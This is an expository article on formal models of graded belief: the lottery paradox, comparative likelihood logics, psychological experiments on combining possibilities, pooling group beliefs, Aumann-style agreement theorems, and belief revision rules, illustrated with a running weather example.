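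The condition also ensures that agents keep their beliefs when they learn something they already believed. *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* gives an example where this fails, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which we can assign to dry, rain and hail. Ann believes that it is not raining and that it is not hailing, each with probability 0.6. She then learns that it is not raining. Her probability for dry weather rises to 0.2 / 0.6, or ⅓, and her probability for hail rises to ⅔. She now believes that it is hailing, so confirming one of her beliefs has reversed the other.

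Yet the condition does not require the maximum. The same paper describes a measure on three worlds that meets it even though two weak possibilities add up. Suppose the worlds are dry, rain and hail, each with the value ½. "Dry or rain" and "dry or hail" also have the value ½, but "rain or hail" has the value 1. Neither rain nor hail is more plausible than dry weather, but "rain or hail" is. Such an agent might have seen a long run of increasingly confident forecasts, half of them for rain and half for hail, each of which makes wet weather more certain without settling which kind.

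### The lottery problem

A probability just above ½ is a low standard for belief, but raising the standard does not stop an agent from holding beliefs that cannot all be true. According to the Lockean thesis, an agent should believe a statement exactly when its probability is above some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a threshold of 0.98 and a fair lottery in which exactly one of 100 tickets wins. Each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing, so Ann believes of each one that it will lose. She is also certain that one of them will win, so she has 101 beliefs that cannot all be true. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

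Small doubts can add up when beliefs are combined. If each of n statements has a probability of at least 1 − δ, the probability of their conjunction may be as low as 1 − nδ. Ann can safely combine two or three beliefs that are each 0.99 probable, but not a hundred.

Ranks avoid the contradiction, but they also prevent Ann from believing of any ticket that it will lose, even in a lottery with a million tickets. The tickets are all alike, so they must have the same rank, and since some world has rank 0, that rank is 0. The rule for "or" excludes the solution that Go and Anderson suggest in *Behavioural And Theoretical Support for Ranking Theory as an Alternative Model*, which is to give every ticket a high rank of disbelief. "Some ticket will win" would then have the same high rank, although Ann is certain of it.

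Philosophers have rejected different assumptions behind the puzzle. Richard Jeffrey gave up all-or-nothing belief and kept only degrees of belief. Richard Foley kept all-or-nothing belief but denied that it must be closed under conjunction. Keith Frankish treats beliefs and degrees of belief as two attitudes, neither of which reduces to the other. Foley's answer still permits arguments from a few well-supported premises, because their combined chance of error can still be small.

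Hannes Leitgeb's stability account keeps both conjunction and a threshold, but lets the threshold depend on the agent's probabilities. A set of worlds is stable if its probability stays above ½ whatever the agent learns, as long as the new information does not exclude the whole set. The hardest case is when the new information leaves only one world in the set and every world outside it. So if there are finitely many worlds, each with positive probability, a set is stable exactly when each of its members is more probable than all the worlds outside it together. The agent believes whatever is true throughout some chosen stable set. These beliefs are closed under conjunction, because if two statements are each true throughout the set, so is their conjunction.

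| Probabilities | Stable sets | Strongest belief available |
|---|---|---|
| dry 0.70, rain 0.25, hail 0.05 | {dry}, {dry, rain}, all worlds | it is dry |
| dry 0.4, rain 0.3, hail 0.3 | all worlds | only what is certain |
| dry 0.4, six kinds of wet weather 0.1 each | all worlds | only what is certain |
| 100 tickets, 0.01 each | all worlds | only what is certain |

The account allows belief in dry weather only when dry weather is more plausible than all the alternatives combined. In such cases, dry weather is more plausible than wet weather whether we add plausibilities or take their maximum.

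However, what an agent believes now depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If Ann distinguishes only between "my ticket wins" and "my ticket loses", the second has probability 0.99, and she may believe that she will lose. If Ben treats a win by each of the 100 tickets as a separate possibility, he may not believe that Ann will lose, even though he gives it the same probability. Leitgeb accepts this dependence. It is harder to accept in a logic for several agents, because the usual models describe all the agents with one set of worlds and would also have to include each agent's way of dividing that set.

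### Logics of "at least as likely as"

Logicians can also take comparison as basic and ask which laws it obeys. In 1975 Peter Gärdenfors presented such a logic for probability, which, as Bílková and colleagues note, also allows comparisons of comparisons. Here φ ⪰ ψ means that φ is at least as likely as ψ, and φ ≻ ψ means that φ is strictly more likely. Under both addition and the maximum, any two statements are comparable, and a statement is at least as likely as any statement that implies it. Addition and the maximum differ on the following laws.

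| Law | Addition | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| If φ ⪰ ψ and φ ⪰ χ, then φ ⪰ (ψ ∨ χ) | fails | holds |
| If φ ≻ ψ, and χ is incompatible with both, then (φ ∨ χ) ≻ (ψ ∨ χ) | holds | fails |
| If φ ⪰ ψ, then ¬ψ ⪰ ¬φ | holds | fails |

The first law is the maximum rule in another form. Let φ be whichever of ψ and χ is likelier. The law implies that φ is at least as likely as "ψ or χ". Since φ implies "ψ or χ", "ψ or χ" is also at least as likely as φ, so the two are equally likely.

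The maximum breaks the second law because a highly plausible alternative hides differences between the others. If dry, rain and hail have possibilities 1, 0.5 and 0.1, rain is more plausible than hail, but "dry or rain" and "dry or hail" both have the value 1. The third law fails for a similar reason. "Dry" is as plausible as "dry or rain", but its negation, "rain or hail", is more plausible than "hail", the negation of "dry or rain".

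Bruno de Finetti had proposed a law like the second as the mark of probability. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that it is not enough. Number five worlds from 1 to 5 and suppose that an agent makes these four comparisons:

- {4} is less likely than {1, 3};
- {2, 3} is less likely than {1, 4};
- {1, 5} is less likely than {3, 4};
- {1, 3, 4} is less likely than {2, 5}.

An order that includes all four comparisons can obey de Finetti's law, but no probability measure can produce it. Worlds 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, and worlds 2 and 5 each appear once on each side. The probabilities on the two sides must therefore add up to the same total, yet the four comparisons make the left total smaller.

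The missing axioms exclude every such conflict. They apply to any two equally long lists of sets in which each world occurs as often in one list as in the other. If every set in the first list except the last is at most as likely as its counterpart in the second, then the last set in the first list must be at least as likely as its counterpart. There is one axiom for each length of list. These axioms also suit logics that compare how many accessible worlds satisfy each statement, because numbers of worlds add up as probabilities do. Wiebe van der Hoek took this approach in 1996.

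Belief functions need to satisfy only a weaker law, which Bílková and colleagues include in their summary of these results. If X is part of Y and strictly less likely than Y, it stays less likely after we add a set that does not overlap Y to both. Possibility measures break even this law. Hail is less plausible than "rain or hail", but the two become equally plausible after we add dry weather to both.

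Linguists have used the first law in the table to test theories of the English word "likely". In Angelika Kratzer's theory, speakers order worlds, and φ is at least as likely as ψ if every ψ-world has some φ-world at least as high in the order. This amounts to using the maximum, with each proposition ranked by its highest world. If dry weather is at least as likely as drizzle, at least as likely as rain, and so on for each kind of wet weather, the theory implies that dry weather is at least as likely as wet weather. English speakers would not accept that inference for Ann's probabilities. Daniel Lassiter discussed this "disjunction puzzle" in a 2015 paper and favours a theory based on probability.

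But the example can be handled without numbers. In 2013 Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard showed that an order on worlds can avoid the faulty inference if φ counts as at least as likely as ψ only when each ψ-world can be matched with a different φ-world that is at least as high. The one dry world can match only one of the six wet worlds, and no wet world is high enough to match the dry one, so neither dry nor wet weather comes out as at least as likely as the other. That is sensible, because the order alone doesn't settle the question. The puzzle is good evidence that "likely" doesn't depend only on the highest world, but weaker evidence that its meaning involves probabilities. It also leaves open whether people use "plausible" in the same way.

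### How people combine possibilities

Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné (2003), in *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty*, tested the two rules directly. Two of their four experiments examined the basic measures of possibility theory. The researchers then used a new response scale, the Ψ-scale, to compare how possibility theory and probability theory treat "or" and "and". They concluded that human judgment is essentially qualitative and closer to possibility theory than to probability theory. They also described a qualitative rule that expert radiologists used for "and".

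*The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) describes a raffle very similar to the example of dry and wet weather. You hold three of ten tickets. In one version seven other people hold one ticket each, and in the other a single person holds all seven. Your chance of winning is 3 in 10 either way, and participants' numerical estimates hardly differed. But the distribution of the other tickets affected participants' certainty when they answered in words, as well as their concern and their choices. The results suggest that people compare their own outcome with its strongest rival, as they would if they combined the alternatives by taking the maximum. *The influence of alternative outcomes on gut-level perceptions of certainty* (2001) reports three more experiments with the same effect.

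So whether people add possibilities together may depend on whether they answer in words or numbers. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, compared the two in a study of 440 psychology students at Iowa State University. Each student read four stories with two to four possible outcomes, exactly one of which had to be true. In one version of each story the evidence supported all the outcomes, and in the other it supported none of them well. Half the design used a scale of eleven percentages and half used eleven phrases from "impossible" to "certain", both scored from 0 to 10. The table gives the average total of a student's scores for all the outcomes of a story. If the percentages obey the rules of probability, this total is 10.

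| Story and scale | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates for an award, percentages | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Two candidates for an award, phrases | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Four suspects, percentages | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Four suspects, phrases | 19.4 | 21.5 |

We cannot compare the sums for phrases with 10, because "quite likely" has no fixed value in percentages. The rise from 10.3 to 12.4 is informative, however, because it shows that when both candidates looked strong, students became more certain of one without becoming correspondingly less certain of the other. With percentages the sum barely moved, perhaps because using percentages reminds people that the shares must come to 100. In a second experiment, asking participants for percentages first made their later choices more consistent with probability. Asking for numbers can therefore create some of the additivity it is meant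 to measure. With four suspects, however, even the percentages added up to about 132.

In possibility theory, a statement and its negation can both be entirely possible, but at least one of them must have degree 1. Windschitl describes experiments by McKenzie in which people learned the symptoms of two invented diseases and then judged patients who had exactly one of them. When people had learned about each disease separately and the symptoms fitted neither, their two estimates tended to total less than 1. Such estimates break the rules of probability, and they also break those of possibility theory because neither disease has degree 1.

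Other findings also fit neither rule well. Windschitl's *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* reports six experiments in which adding very implausible alternatives often made people judge the main outcome more likely. Under addition, new alternatives should lower the main outcome's share or leave it unchanged, and under the maximum rule they should make no difference. The effect appeared in verbal judgments and bets but not in numerical estimates, and it grew under time pressure. But *Likelihood judgment based on previously observed outcomes*, by Windschitl, Young and Jenson, found that the distribution of the alternatives also affected numerical probabilities when participants had learned the frequencies by observation.

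A middle position may describe people better. In Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, a psychological account, the judged probability of a hypothesis is its support divided by the combined support for it and its alternative. Suppose the evidence gives dry weather a support of 4 and each of six kinds of wet weather a support of 1. If the six supports add up in full, dry weather gets 4/10, or 0.4. If wet weather has only the support of its strongest kind, dry weather gets 4/5, or 0.8. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) starts from support theory's claim that packing alternatives together reduces their perceived support. On that view, people who think of "wet weather" as a single alternative give it less support than its six kinds would get in total if considered separately.

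Go and Anderson recently tested ranks themselves in five experiments, each with 63 to 291 University of Waterloo students. In the last, 291 students considered an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in unknown proportions. On a scale from 0 (no surprise) to infinity (impossible), they rated how surprised they would be to draw red, black, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The ratings did not differ between the four results, although a black or yellow ball is twice as probable as a red one.

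The experiment is weak evidence for the ranking rule for "or". Adding a colour did not make the result less surprising, which fits the rule, but many students seem not to have used the scale as ranking theory assumes. By that theory, each student should have given 0 to at least one of "red" and "black or yellow", and to at least one of "black" and "red or yellow". At least half of all the ratings would then have been 0, which is hard to reconcile with the median rating of 4 for this urn.

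Baratgin and Politzer (2006), in *Is the mind Bayesian?*, point out that a mismatch between people's judgments and probability theory counts against the participants if researchers treat the theory as the standard of good reasoning, and against the theory if they treat it as a description of how people reason. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which interpretation is right, and the same holds when they test possibility theory. Experiments can show that people who answer in words often attend to the strongest rival, but whether they should depends on what they use the answer for. Someone who pays more for three of ten raffle tickets because the other seven have different owners is making a mistake, however common, since the chance of winning is still three in ten.

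## Comparing and pooling the degrees of different agents

"Ann finds hail less plausible than rain" compares two of Ann's own degrees, while "Ann finds hail less plausible than Ben does" compares one of her degrees with one of his. The second comparison makes sense only if the two degrees lie on the same scale. A group that combines its members' opinions also needs a common scale, because it has to weigh one member's degrees against another's.

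### What makes two agents' degrees comparable

In epistemic Gödel logic, the formula ◇_a p → ◇_b p has the value 1 exactly when a finds p at most as plausible as b does. The comparison makes sense because the agents share a scale. The value of p at each world is the same for everyone, and ◇_a p is the highest value of p among the worlds that a cannot rule out, and likewise for b. If p is "Paul is tall", the formula compares the greatest height that Alice cannot rule out with the greatest height that Brittney cannot rule out. It therefore compares their information, not their confidence. The comparison also requires that they mean the same by "tall", which may not be true.

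The rescaling lemma of Bílková and colleagues preserves these comparisons because it applies the same function to every agent's values. Rescaling only one agent's values can change them. Suppose ◇_Ann p is 0.4 and ◇_Ben p is 0.38, so that ◇_Ann p → ◇_Ben p has the value 0.38. The function 3x² − 2x³, which the lemma permits, maps 0.4 to 0.352. Applying it only to Ann's degrees preserves their order but changes the value of the implication to 1.

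When accessibility is crisp, Ann has only the degrees she shares with the other agents, so we can't change hers alone. With possibility distributions, we can change her degrees and still preserve their order. Suppose Ann gives dry weather 1, rain 0.5 and hail 0.2, while Ben gives hail 0.4. If we raise Ann's degree for hail to 0.45, she still orders the three kinds of weather the same way, but she now finds hail more plausible than Ben does. To rule out such a change, we have to stipulate that 0.4 is the same degree for both of them.

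Plausibility orders allow us to compare different agents' degrees of plausibility only in extreme cases. They can show that Ann considers hail possible and Ben does not. But if both consider it possible and rank it last, the two orders do not determine who finds it more plausible.

Ranks are only slightly better for comparing agents. Hild and Spohn's method measures an agent's ranks only up to a choice of unit, which has to be made separately for each agent. If hail has rank 3 for Ann and rank 2 for Ben, it looks more plausible for Ben. Doubling all his ranks raises his 2 to 4 and reverses the comparison, although nothing observable about him has changed. Ratios don't depend on the unit, so we can still ask whether hail is more implausible relative to rain for Ann than for Ben. Ranks 0 and infinity also mean the same for everyone. Aucher's logic assumes that all agents have the same scale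 of degrees with the same highest rank, which we couldn't establish by measurement.

Probability has a common unit, because every agent gives the set of all worlds probability 1 and addition determines what counts as a given fraction of it. Suppose Ann finds hail exactly as likely as drawing one of 5 marked tickets from a fair lottery of 100, while Ben finds it about as likely as drawing one of 17. Then Ben finds hail more likely than Ann does. Bets allow a similar comparison. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) defines belief at a threshold c as willingness to bet at odds better than c, so at some thresholds Ben believes that it is hailing and Ann does not. The lottery is the better test because people differ in how much they dislike risk, and in the lottery each agent only chooses between two ways of winning the same prize.

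Philosophers disagree about whether comparing different agents' degrees of confidence requires anything beyond each agent's own order. Comparativists hold that being more confident of one thing than of another is more basic than having a degree of confidence. H. Orri Stefánsson has argued that they can still explain comparisons between people. On his account, if an agent's comparisons are rich and regular enough, they determine how far the agent's confidence in a statement falls short of certainty, and we can compare these distances between agents. Edward Elliott considers this explanation inadequate and proposes that confidence is a dimensionless quantity, which, like a proportion, needs no unit. Elliott's *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief* (2022) also questions whether purely ordinal comparisons can give meaning to claims about ratios of belief.

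The lottery places each agent's confidence in hail on that agent's own scale from impossibility to certainty. To conclude that Ben is more confident than Ann, we must also assume that certainty is equally strong for both. This assumption is reasonable if degrees of belief are meant to guide bets and decisions, since someone who is certain will accept any odds. It is less obvious if the degrees measure a feeling of conviction.

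### Pooling weighted beliefs

A common scale matters even more when a group pools its beliefs. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025), in *Graded Distributed Belief*, compute a group's degrees of belief from what its members explicitly believe. Each agent has a belief base that gives every statement a weight, which is a natural number or infinity. Statements that the agent does not explicitly believe have weight 0. A belief base can include statements about other agents' belief bases, so a world consists of the facts and everyone's belief bases. The logic rests on three definitions:

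- the weight of a statement for a group is the sum of its weights for the members;
- the implausibility of a world for a group is the total weight of the group's beliefs that are false in that world;
- a group J believes φ to degree k, written □_J^k φ, if φ is true in every world whose implausibility for J is at most k.

The degree also measures how much the group could stop believing without losing φ. Suppose the group gives up some beliefs with a total weight of at most k. If φ no longer follows from the rest, there is a world in which φ is false and all the remaining beliefs are true. The group gave up every belief that is false there, so the world's implausibility is at most k. Conversely, if φ is false in a world of implausibility at most k, the group loses φ by giving up the beliefs that are false there. So the group believes φ to degree k if φ would still follow after the group gave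 up any beliefs with a total weight of up to k. The highest such degree is one less than the implausibility of the least implausible world where φ is false.

Lorini and Rozplokhas illustrate this with a committee of four deciding whether to fund a project. All four believe the project deserves funding if and only if its idea is innovative and its research team is strong. Lorini and Rozplokhas leave the weights as variables. Suppose each member gives this rule a weight of 3. Ann believes with weight 2 that the idea is innovative, and Cath believes with weight 1 that it is not. Bob believes with weight 4 that the team is strong, and John believes with weight 3 that it is not. The table gives the implausibility of the four kinds of world that obey the rule.

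| World | Ann and Bob | Cath and John | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative idea, strong team, fund | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Innovative idea, weak team, don't fund | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary idea, strong team, don't fund | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ordinary idea, weak team, don't fund | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Breaking the rule adds 6 to a world's implausibility for each pair and 12 for the whole committee, so worlds that break it do not affect the results below.

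For Ann and Bob, the least implausible world without funding has implausibility 2, so together they believe "fund" to degree 1. Neither could reach this conclusion alone, because each has a view on only one of the two conditions. For Cath and John, the least implausible world with funding has implausibility 4, so they believe "don't fund" to degree 3. Funding requires both conditions, so Ann and Bob would lose their conclusion by giving up just the weaker of their two beliefs. Cath and John would have to give up both of theirs, since either one is enough to rule out funding.

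Taken together, the beliefs of all four are inconsistent, and the logic measures their disagreement by the least total weight of beliefs they would have to give up to restore consistency. No world has an implausibility below 4 for the whole committee, so the disagreement is at least 4. They would give up the least weight by dropping Cath's belief about the idea, with weight 1, and John's belief about the team, with weight 3. In symbols, disagreement of at least k is □_J^(k−1) ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. Further conflicting beliefs could increase the disagreement.

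The pooled beliefs favour funding, since the most plausible world with funding has implausibility 4 and the most plausible worlds without it have 5. This is surprising because Cath and John hold their conclusion more firmly than Ann and Bob hold theirs. A vote would also have gone against funding, because Cath and John can each infer on their own that the project does not deserve it, while Ann and Bob would have to abstain. Pooling favours funding because it treats the two conditions separately, and on each the supporting belief is stronger than the opposing one, by 2 to 1 and by 4 to 3.

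Because the margins are so narrow, the result is sensitive to how the weights are combined. Lorini and Rozplokhas state that adding them assumes that the agents are independent and that everybody's weights count equally, which they call epistemic egalitarianism. Suppose Cath also believes with weight 2 that the team is weak, but only because John told her so. The group's weight for "the team is weak" then rises from 3 to 5. This raises the implausibility of the world with funding to 6, while the world with an innovative idea and a weak team stays at 5. The committee now leans against funding, although it has no new evidence about the team.

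The result of equal weighting depends on the unit, as comparisons of ranks do. If we double all of John's weights, every world becomes twice as implausible for him, so his ordering of the worlds and the ratios between their implausibilities stay the same. But the world with funding now has implausibility 7 for the committee, while the world with an innovative idea and a weak team still has 5. Changing the unit for one member therefore reverses the group's conclusion. Expertise or a record of past accuracy might justify a particular choice of units, but nothing in John's own beliefs does.

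Lorini and Rozplokhas plan a qualitative version that replaces the sums with set inclusion. It could count a world as more plausible than another only if the beliefs that are false in it form a proper subset of those that are false in the other. This would not need a common unit, but the committee would have no way to choose among the four worlds in the table. In each of them, a different pair of beliefs is false, one about the idea and one about the team. No pair contains another, so no two of the worlds are comparable.

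The logic has a complete set of axioms. The most distinctive one describes how a world's implausibility for a group divides among its members. For example, if Ann believes φ to degree 1 and Bob believes it to degree 2, together they believe it to degree 4, because any world where φ is false has an implausibility of at least 2 for Ann and at least 3 for Bob, and so at least 5 for the two together. It also follows that a group believes whatever any of its subgroups believes, at least as firmly. Testing whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, as is testing validity in epistemic Gödel logic with two or more agents.

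### Agreement theorems

The committee's members start out with conflicting beliefs, whereas agreement theorems concern agents who start with the same opinions and differ only in what they have learned since. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if such agents have common knowledge of their probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal.

A statement is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Pacuit and Yang define common knowledge using self-evident sets. A set of worlds is self-evident if, in each of its worlds, every agent knows that the actual world belongs to the set. A statement is common knowledge at a world if it is true throughout some self-evident set that contains the world.

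The theorem has a short proof when every cell has positive probability:

1. Let Z be a self-evident set throughout which Ann's probability for E is r and Ben's is s.
2. Z consists of whole cells of Ann's. Since E has probability r given each of them, it has probability r given Z.
3. Z also consists of whole cells of Ben's, so by the same reasoning E has probability s given Z.
4. Ann and Ben share a prior, so r = s.

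In the weather case, Ann gives rain a probability of 0.25 and Ben gives it 5/6. They can disagree because Ann does not know Ben's probability. Their disagreement is even common knowledge, since Ben's probability is either 0 or 5/6 in every world. The theorem excludes only common knowledge of the two values.

Agents can agree without having pooled their information. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and shows one to Ann and the other to Ben. Both give "the coins match" a probability of ½ whatever they see, and this is common knowledge. They could still learn whether the coins match by telling each other what they saw, even though their probabilities already agree, as Aumann's theorem requires.

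Full common knowledge is a demanding condition, so Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced it in 1989 with common p-belief. A set of worlds is p-self-evident if, in each of its worlds, every agent gives the set a probability of at least p. A statement is commonly p-believed at a world if the world lies in some p-self-evident set throughout which every agent gives the statement a probability of at least p. By their theorem, as Zvika Neeman refined it in 1996, if agents with a common prior commonly p-believe what their probabilities for an event are, these probabilities differ by at most 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9.

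The weather case shows that the bound cannot be improved. At the dry world, Ann's probability for dry weather is 0.70 and Ben's is 1. Both are at least 0.7, so the set {dry} is 0.7-self-evident, and Ann and Ben commonly 0.7-believe that their probabilities for dry weather are 0.70 and 1. These differ by 0.30, the most the bound allows. If their common prior for dry weather were 0.9, the difference would be 0.1.

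To derive the bound, let A be the set of worlds where Ann p-believes that the two probabilities are commonly p-believed, and let B be the corresponding set for Ben. Monderer and Samet's argument shows that Ann's probability for E is P(E | A), that Ben's is P(E | B), and that P(B | A) and P(A | B) are both at least p. Suppose B is at least as probable as A. Then no part of their overlap is more probable given B than given A. So P(E | B) can exceed P(E | A) only because of worlds in B outside A, whose total probability given B is at most 1 − p. The same argument for "not E" gives the bound in the other direction.

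### Agreement without probabilities

Pacuit and Yang ask which properties of probability such a proof needs, so that they can extend the theorem to plausibility measures. Two agents with a common prior now share a single measure, with values from one partly ordered scale. The theorem is about the size of a difference, so subtraction must make sense. Pacuit and Yang require a rule of combination, ⊕, and three further conditions:

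- adding a larger value always gives a larger total, so that there is at most one answer to what we must add to one value to get another;
- for every value, there is another that brings the total up to the highest value ⊤;
- if the value of E lies between two limits given each of several non-overlapping sets, it also lies between them given their union.

The last condition plays the same role as steps 2 and 3 in the proof of Aumann's theorem. The bound needs further assumptions, and Pacuit and Yang give two alternative sets of them.

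One set of assumptions uses a multiplication, ⊗, that combines conditional values as multiplication does for probabilities. It also requires that ⊕ be associative and that agents can condition on "E and F" whenever E's value given F is above the lowest possible value. The other set needs no multiplication. It requires that if one part of the overlap between A and B is at least as plausible given A as given B, so is every other part. It also requires that we can always compare how reliable two agents' beliefs are, where the reliability of a belief is how plausible a statement is given that the agent believes it.

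Neither set of assumptions implies the other. In Pacuit and Yang's example, each value is a pair of probabilities, one from each of two priors, and one pair is higher than another only if it is at least as high in both places. Multiplication works as usual, place by place, but some pairs can't be compared. One agent's belief has reliability (½, ½) and the other's has (¼, ⅔), so neither is higher.

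Their theorems apply to lexicographic probabilities, to systems that take conditional probability as basic, and to some models that only order worlds. Possibility measures fail the first condition on addition if ⊕ is the maximum. For example, max(0.5, 0.1) and max(0.5, 0.3) are both 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 from 0.5 has no unique answer.

Approximate agreement then fails, as the weather case shows. Let dry, rain and hail have possibilities 1, 0.5 and 0.1. At the dry world, Ann and Ben both give {dry} possibility 1, the highest value. In the theorem's sense, they therefore commonly believe to the highest degree what their possibilities for rain are. Yet Ann's is 0.5 and Ben's is 0. They can differ because a possibility of 1 for one event doesn't make the alternatives less plausible, whereas a probability of 1 leaves no probability for anything else.

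Aumann's original theorem carries over to ranks. If E has conditional rank r given each of Ann's cells in Z, then E has rank r given Z, because the minimum behaves here as the average does for probability. So if agents start with the same ranks and their conditional ranks for E are common knowledge, those conditional ranks must be equal. The weather example does not contradict this, because Ann does not know Ben's degree for rain.

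Agreement theorems cannot justify comparing two agents' degrees, because they assume a common prior, which already requires a common scale. A common prior also implies something much stronger, that the agents would have the same opinions if they had the same information. Without a common prior, two agents with no private information can have common knowledge that one gives hail a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.30.

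### Common and distributed knowledge in Gödel logic

The epistemic Gödel logic that Bílková and colleagues published in October 2025 can express "Alice and Brittney both know φ" as a conjunction, but it has no operator for common or distributed knowledge. They list both as future work. With crisp accessibility, the standard clause for common knowledge might define its degree at a world as the infimum of φ's values over all worlds reachable by repeated moves within the agents' cells. For distributed knowledge, which is what the agents would know if they pooled their information, the degree might be the infimum over the worlds that lie in every agent's cell.

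In the three-world model for Alice and Brittney, their cells connect all the worlds, so it would be common knowledge to degree ½ that Paul is tall. Their cells at the actual world share only that world, so they could establish that he is tall to exactly degree ½ by pooling what they know. Alice would then no longer find it entirely plausible that he is tall. The rounded models with finite value sets are harder to extend to groups, because each agent has a separate set and the group would need one too.

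The earlier paper *Epistemic Extension of Gödel Logic* added operators for "everyone in the group knows φ" and "φ is common knowledge in the group" to a Gödel logic with graded accessibility. The value of "everyone knows φ" is the lowest degree to which any member knows φ. The value of "φ is common knowledge" is the infimum of the values of "everyone knows φ", "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on.

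The infinite sequence matters because positive introspection fails in this logic. In the muddy children puzzle, children can see mud on each other's faces but not on their own. In the paper's version, the children also have poor eyesight, and one child knows to degree 0.28 that another's face is muddy but only to degree 0.19 that she knows it. Each further "everyone knows" can therefore lower the degree.

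Several familiar laws still hold when every world is fully accessible from itself. For example, if it is common knowledge that φ implies "everyone knows φ", then φ implies that φ is common knowledge. The paper leaves open whether the logic with these operators is sound and complete, and it does not cover distributed knowledge.

No later Gödel logic seems to have filled these gaps by December 2026. The witnessed logic of Ferrari and colleagues has only one □, so it does not distinguish between agents. The closest new work appears to be *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026), which concerns intuitionistic logic, the weaker logic that Gödel logic extends.

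## How degrees change when agents learn something

Announcing a fact to everyone in a group at once is one way to make it common knowledge among them. Suppose it is raining, and a source Ann and Ben both fully trust tells them together that it is not dry. The standard model of such a public announcement, which goes back to Jan Plaza's 1989 work, deletes every world in which the announced statement is false. Here only the rain and hail worlds remain.

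### A trusted announcement

| Ann's degrees | Before: dry, rain, hail | After: rain, hail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility order | dry, then rain, then hail | rain, then hail |
| Ranks | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Probabilities | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 5/6, 1/6 |
| ◇_Ann in crisp Gödel logic | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The order loses its first member and is otherwise unchanged. We calculate Ann's new ranks and probabilities as we did Ben's when he heard something falling. In Gödel logic, rain and hail remain equally plausible, since both statements are two-valued. But the announcement affects what Ann knows about vague statements. "The weather is rough" has the values 0.4 and 0.9 in the remaining worlds, so □_Ann rough rises from 0 to 0.4.

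Ben learns nothing about the weather, since he could already hear that something was falling. But Ann now knows that Ben knows it is not dry, and he knows that she knows it. Their cells are now the same. If they started with the same probabilities, she also knows that he gives rain a probability of 5/6, as she does.

We describe such changes with the formula [!φ]ψ, which means "if φ is true, then ψ is true after φ is announced". Even when ψ is the same statement as φ, it may be false after the announcement. For example, if someone truthfully announces "it is not dry, and Ann does not know it", the statement becomes false immediately afterwards, because Ann now knows that it is not dry.

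The operator is convenient but adds no expressive power to the basic language of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, every formula with announcements is provably equivalent to one without them. The proof uses reduction axioms, which move the operator inwards until it disappears. The axiom for knowledge is

[!φ]□_a ψ ↔ (φ → □_a [!φ]ψ).

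The reduction axiom for knowledge turns a claim about what agent a will know after an announcement into a claim about what a knows now. If every announcement can be removed this way, a complete set of axioms for the logic without announcements can be extended to one for the logic with announcements.

Demey gives a similar axiom for conditional belief:

[!φ]B_a(ψ | α) ↔ (φ → B_a([!φ]ψ | φ ∧ [!φ]α)).

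The announcement operator has to appear on the right because announcing φ may change the truth value of ψ. At present, Ann doesn't know in any world that it is not dry, so on condition that it is not dry, she believes that she doesn't know this. After the announcement, she does know it. Her conditional beliefs about her own or Ben's knowledge therefore don't always match what she will believe after an announcement.

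For probabilities, the same kind of rewriting needs inequalities that combine several terms. "After the announcement, Ann gives rain a probability of at least 0.8" becomes P_Ann(rain) − 0.8P_Ann(not dry) ≥ 0, which is true since 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. If a language can only express that a single probability reaches some threshold, announcements do make it more expressive. "After the announcement, rain has a probability of at least ⅔" would then express that rain is at least twice as likely as hail.

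### Information that agents do not fully trust

Deleting the dry world is too drastic if the source might be wrong. Radical upgrade keeps every world and changes only the order. In Demey's definition, an upgrade with φ makes all φ-worlds more plausible than all non-φ-worlds and keeps the order within each group. An upgrade with "it is not dry" changes Ann's order to rain, hail, dry. She now believes that it is raining and that Ben knows it is not dry, but she knows neither, because the dry world is still in her cell. Unlike a public announcement, an upgrade can be based on a false statement.

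The drawback is that an upgrade always has the same strength. After a doubtful rumour of wet weather, Ann would find even hail more plausible than dry weather. Ranks allow finer adjustments. The general form of Spohn's rule for accepting A with firmness α is:

- a world w in A gets the new rank κ(w) − κ(A);
- a world w outside A gets the new rank κ(w) − κ(¬A) + α.

If Ann accepts "it is not dry" with firmness 2, rain moves from 1 to 0, hail from 3 to 2 and dry from 0 to 2. Hail and dry weather are now equally plausible. With any firmness above 2, dry weather is the least plausible of the three, as it is after a radical upgrade. Infinite firmness has the same effect as deleting the dry world.

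The counterpart in probability theory is Richard Jeffrey's rule, which lets an agent change the probability of A without becoming certain of it. If a report raises Ann's probability for "not dry" from 0.30 to 0.90, dry weather gets 0.10, rain 0.75 and hail 0.15, so rain is still five times as likely as hail.

In Spohn's rule, α measures how firmly the agent ends up believing A, not how strong the evidence is. *Belief Revision II* (Huber 2013) also describes a rule by Prakash Shenoy in which the number measures how far the evidence shifts A relative to its negation. The difference matters if Ann hears two reports.

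| Ann's ranks | Dry | Rain | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Spohn's rule, "not dry" with firmness 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The same again | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shenoy's rule, "not dry" with strength 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same again | 3 | 0 | 2 |

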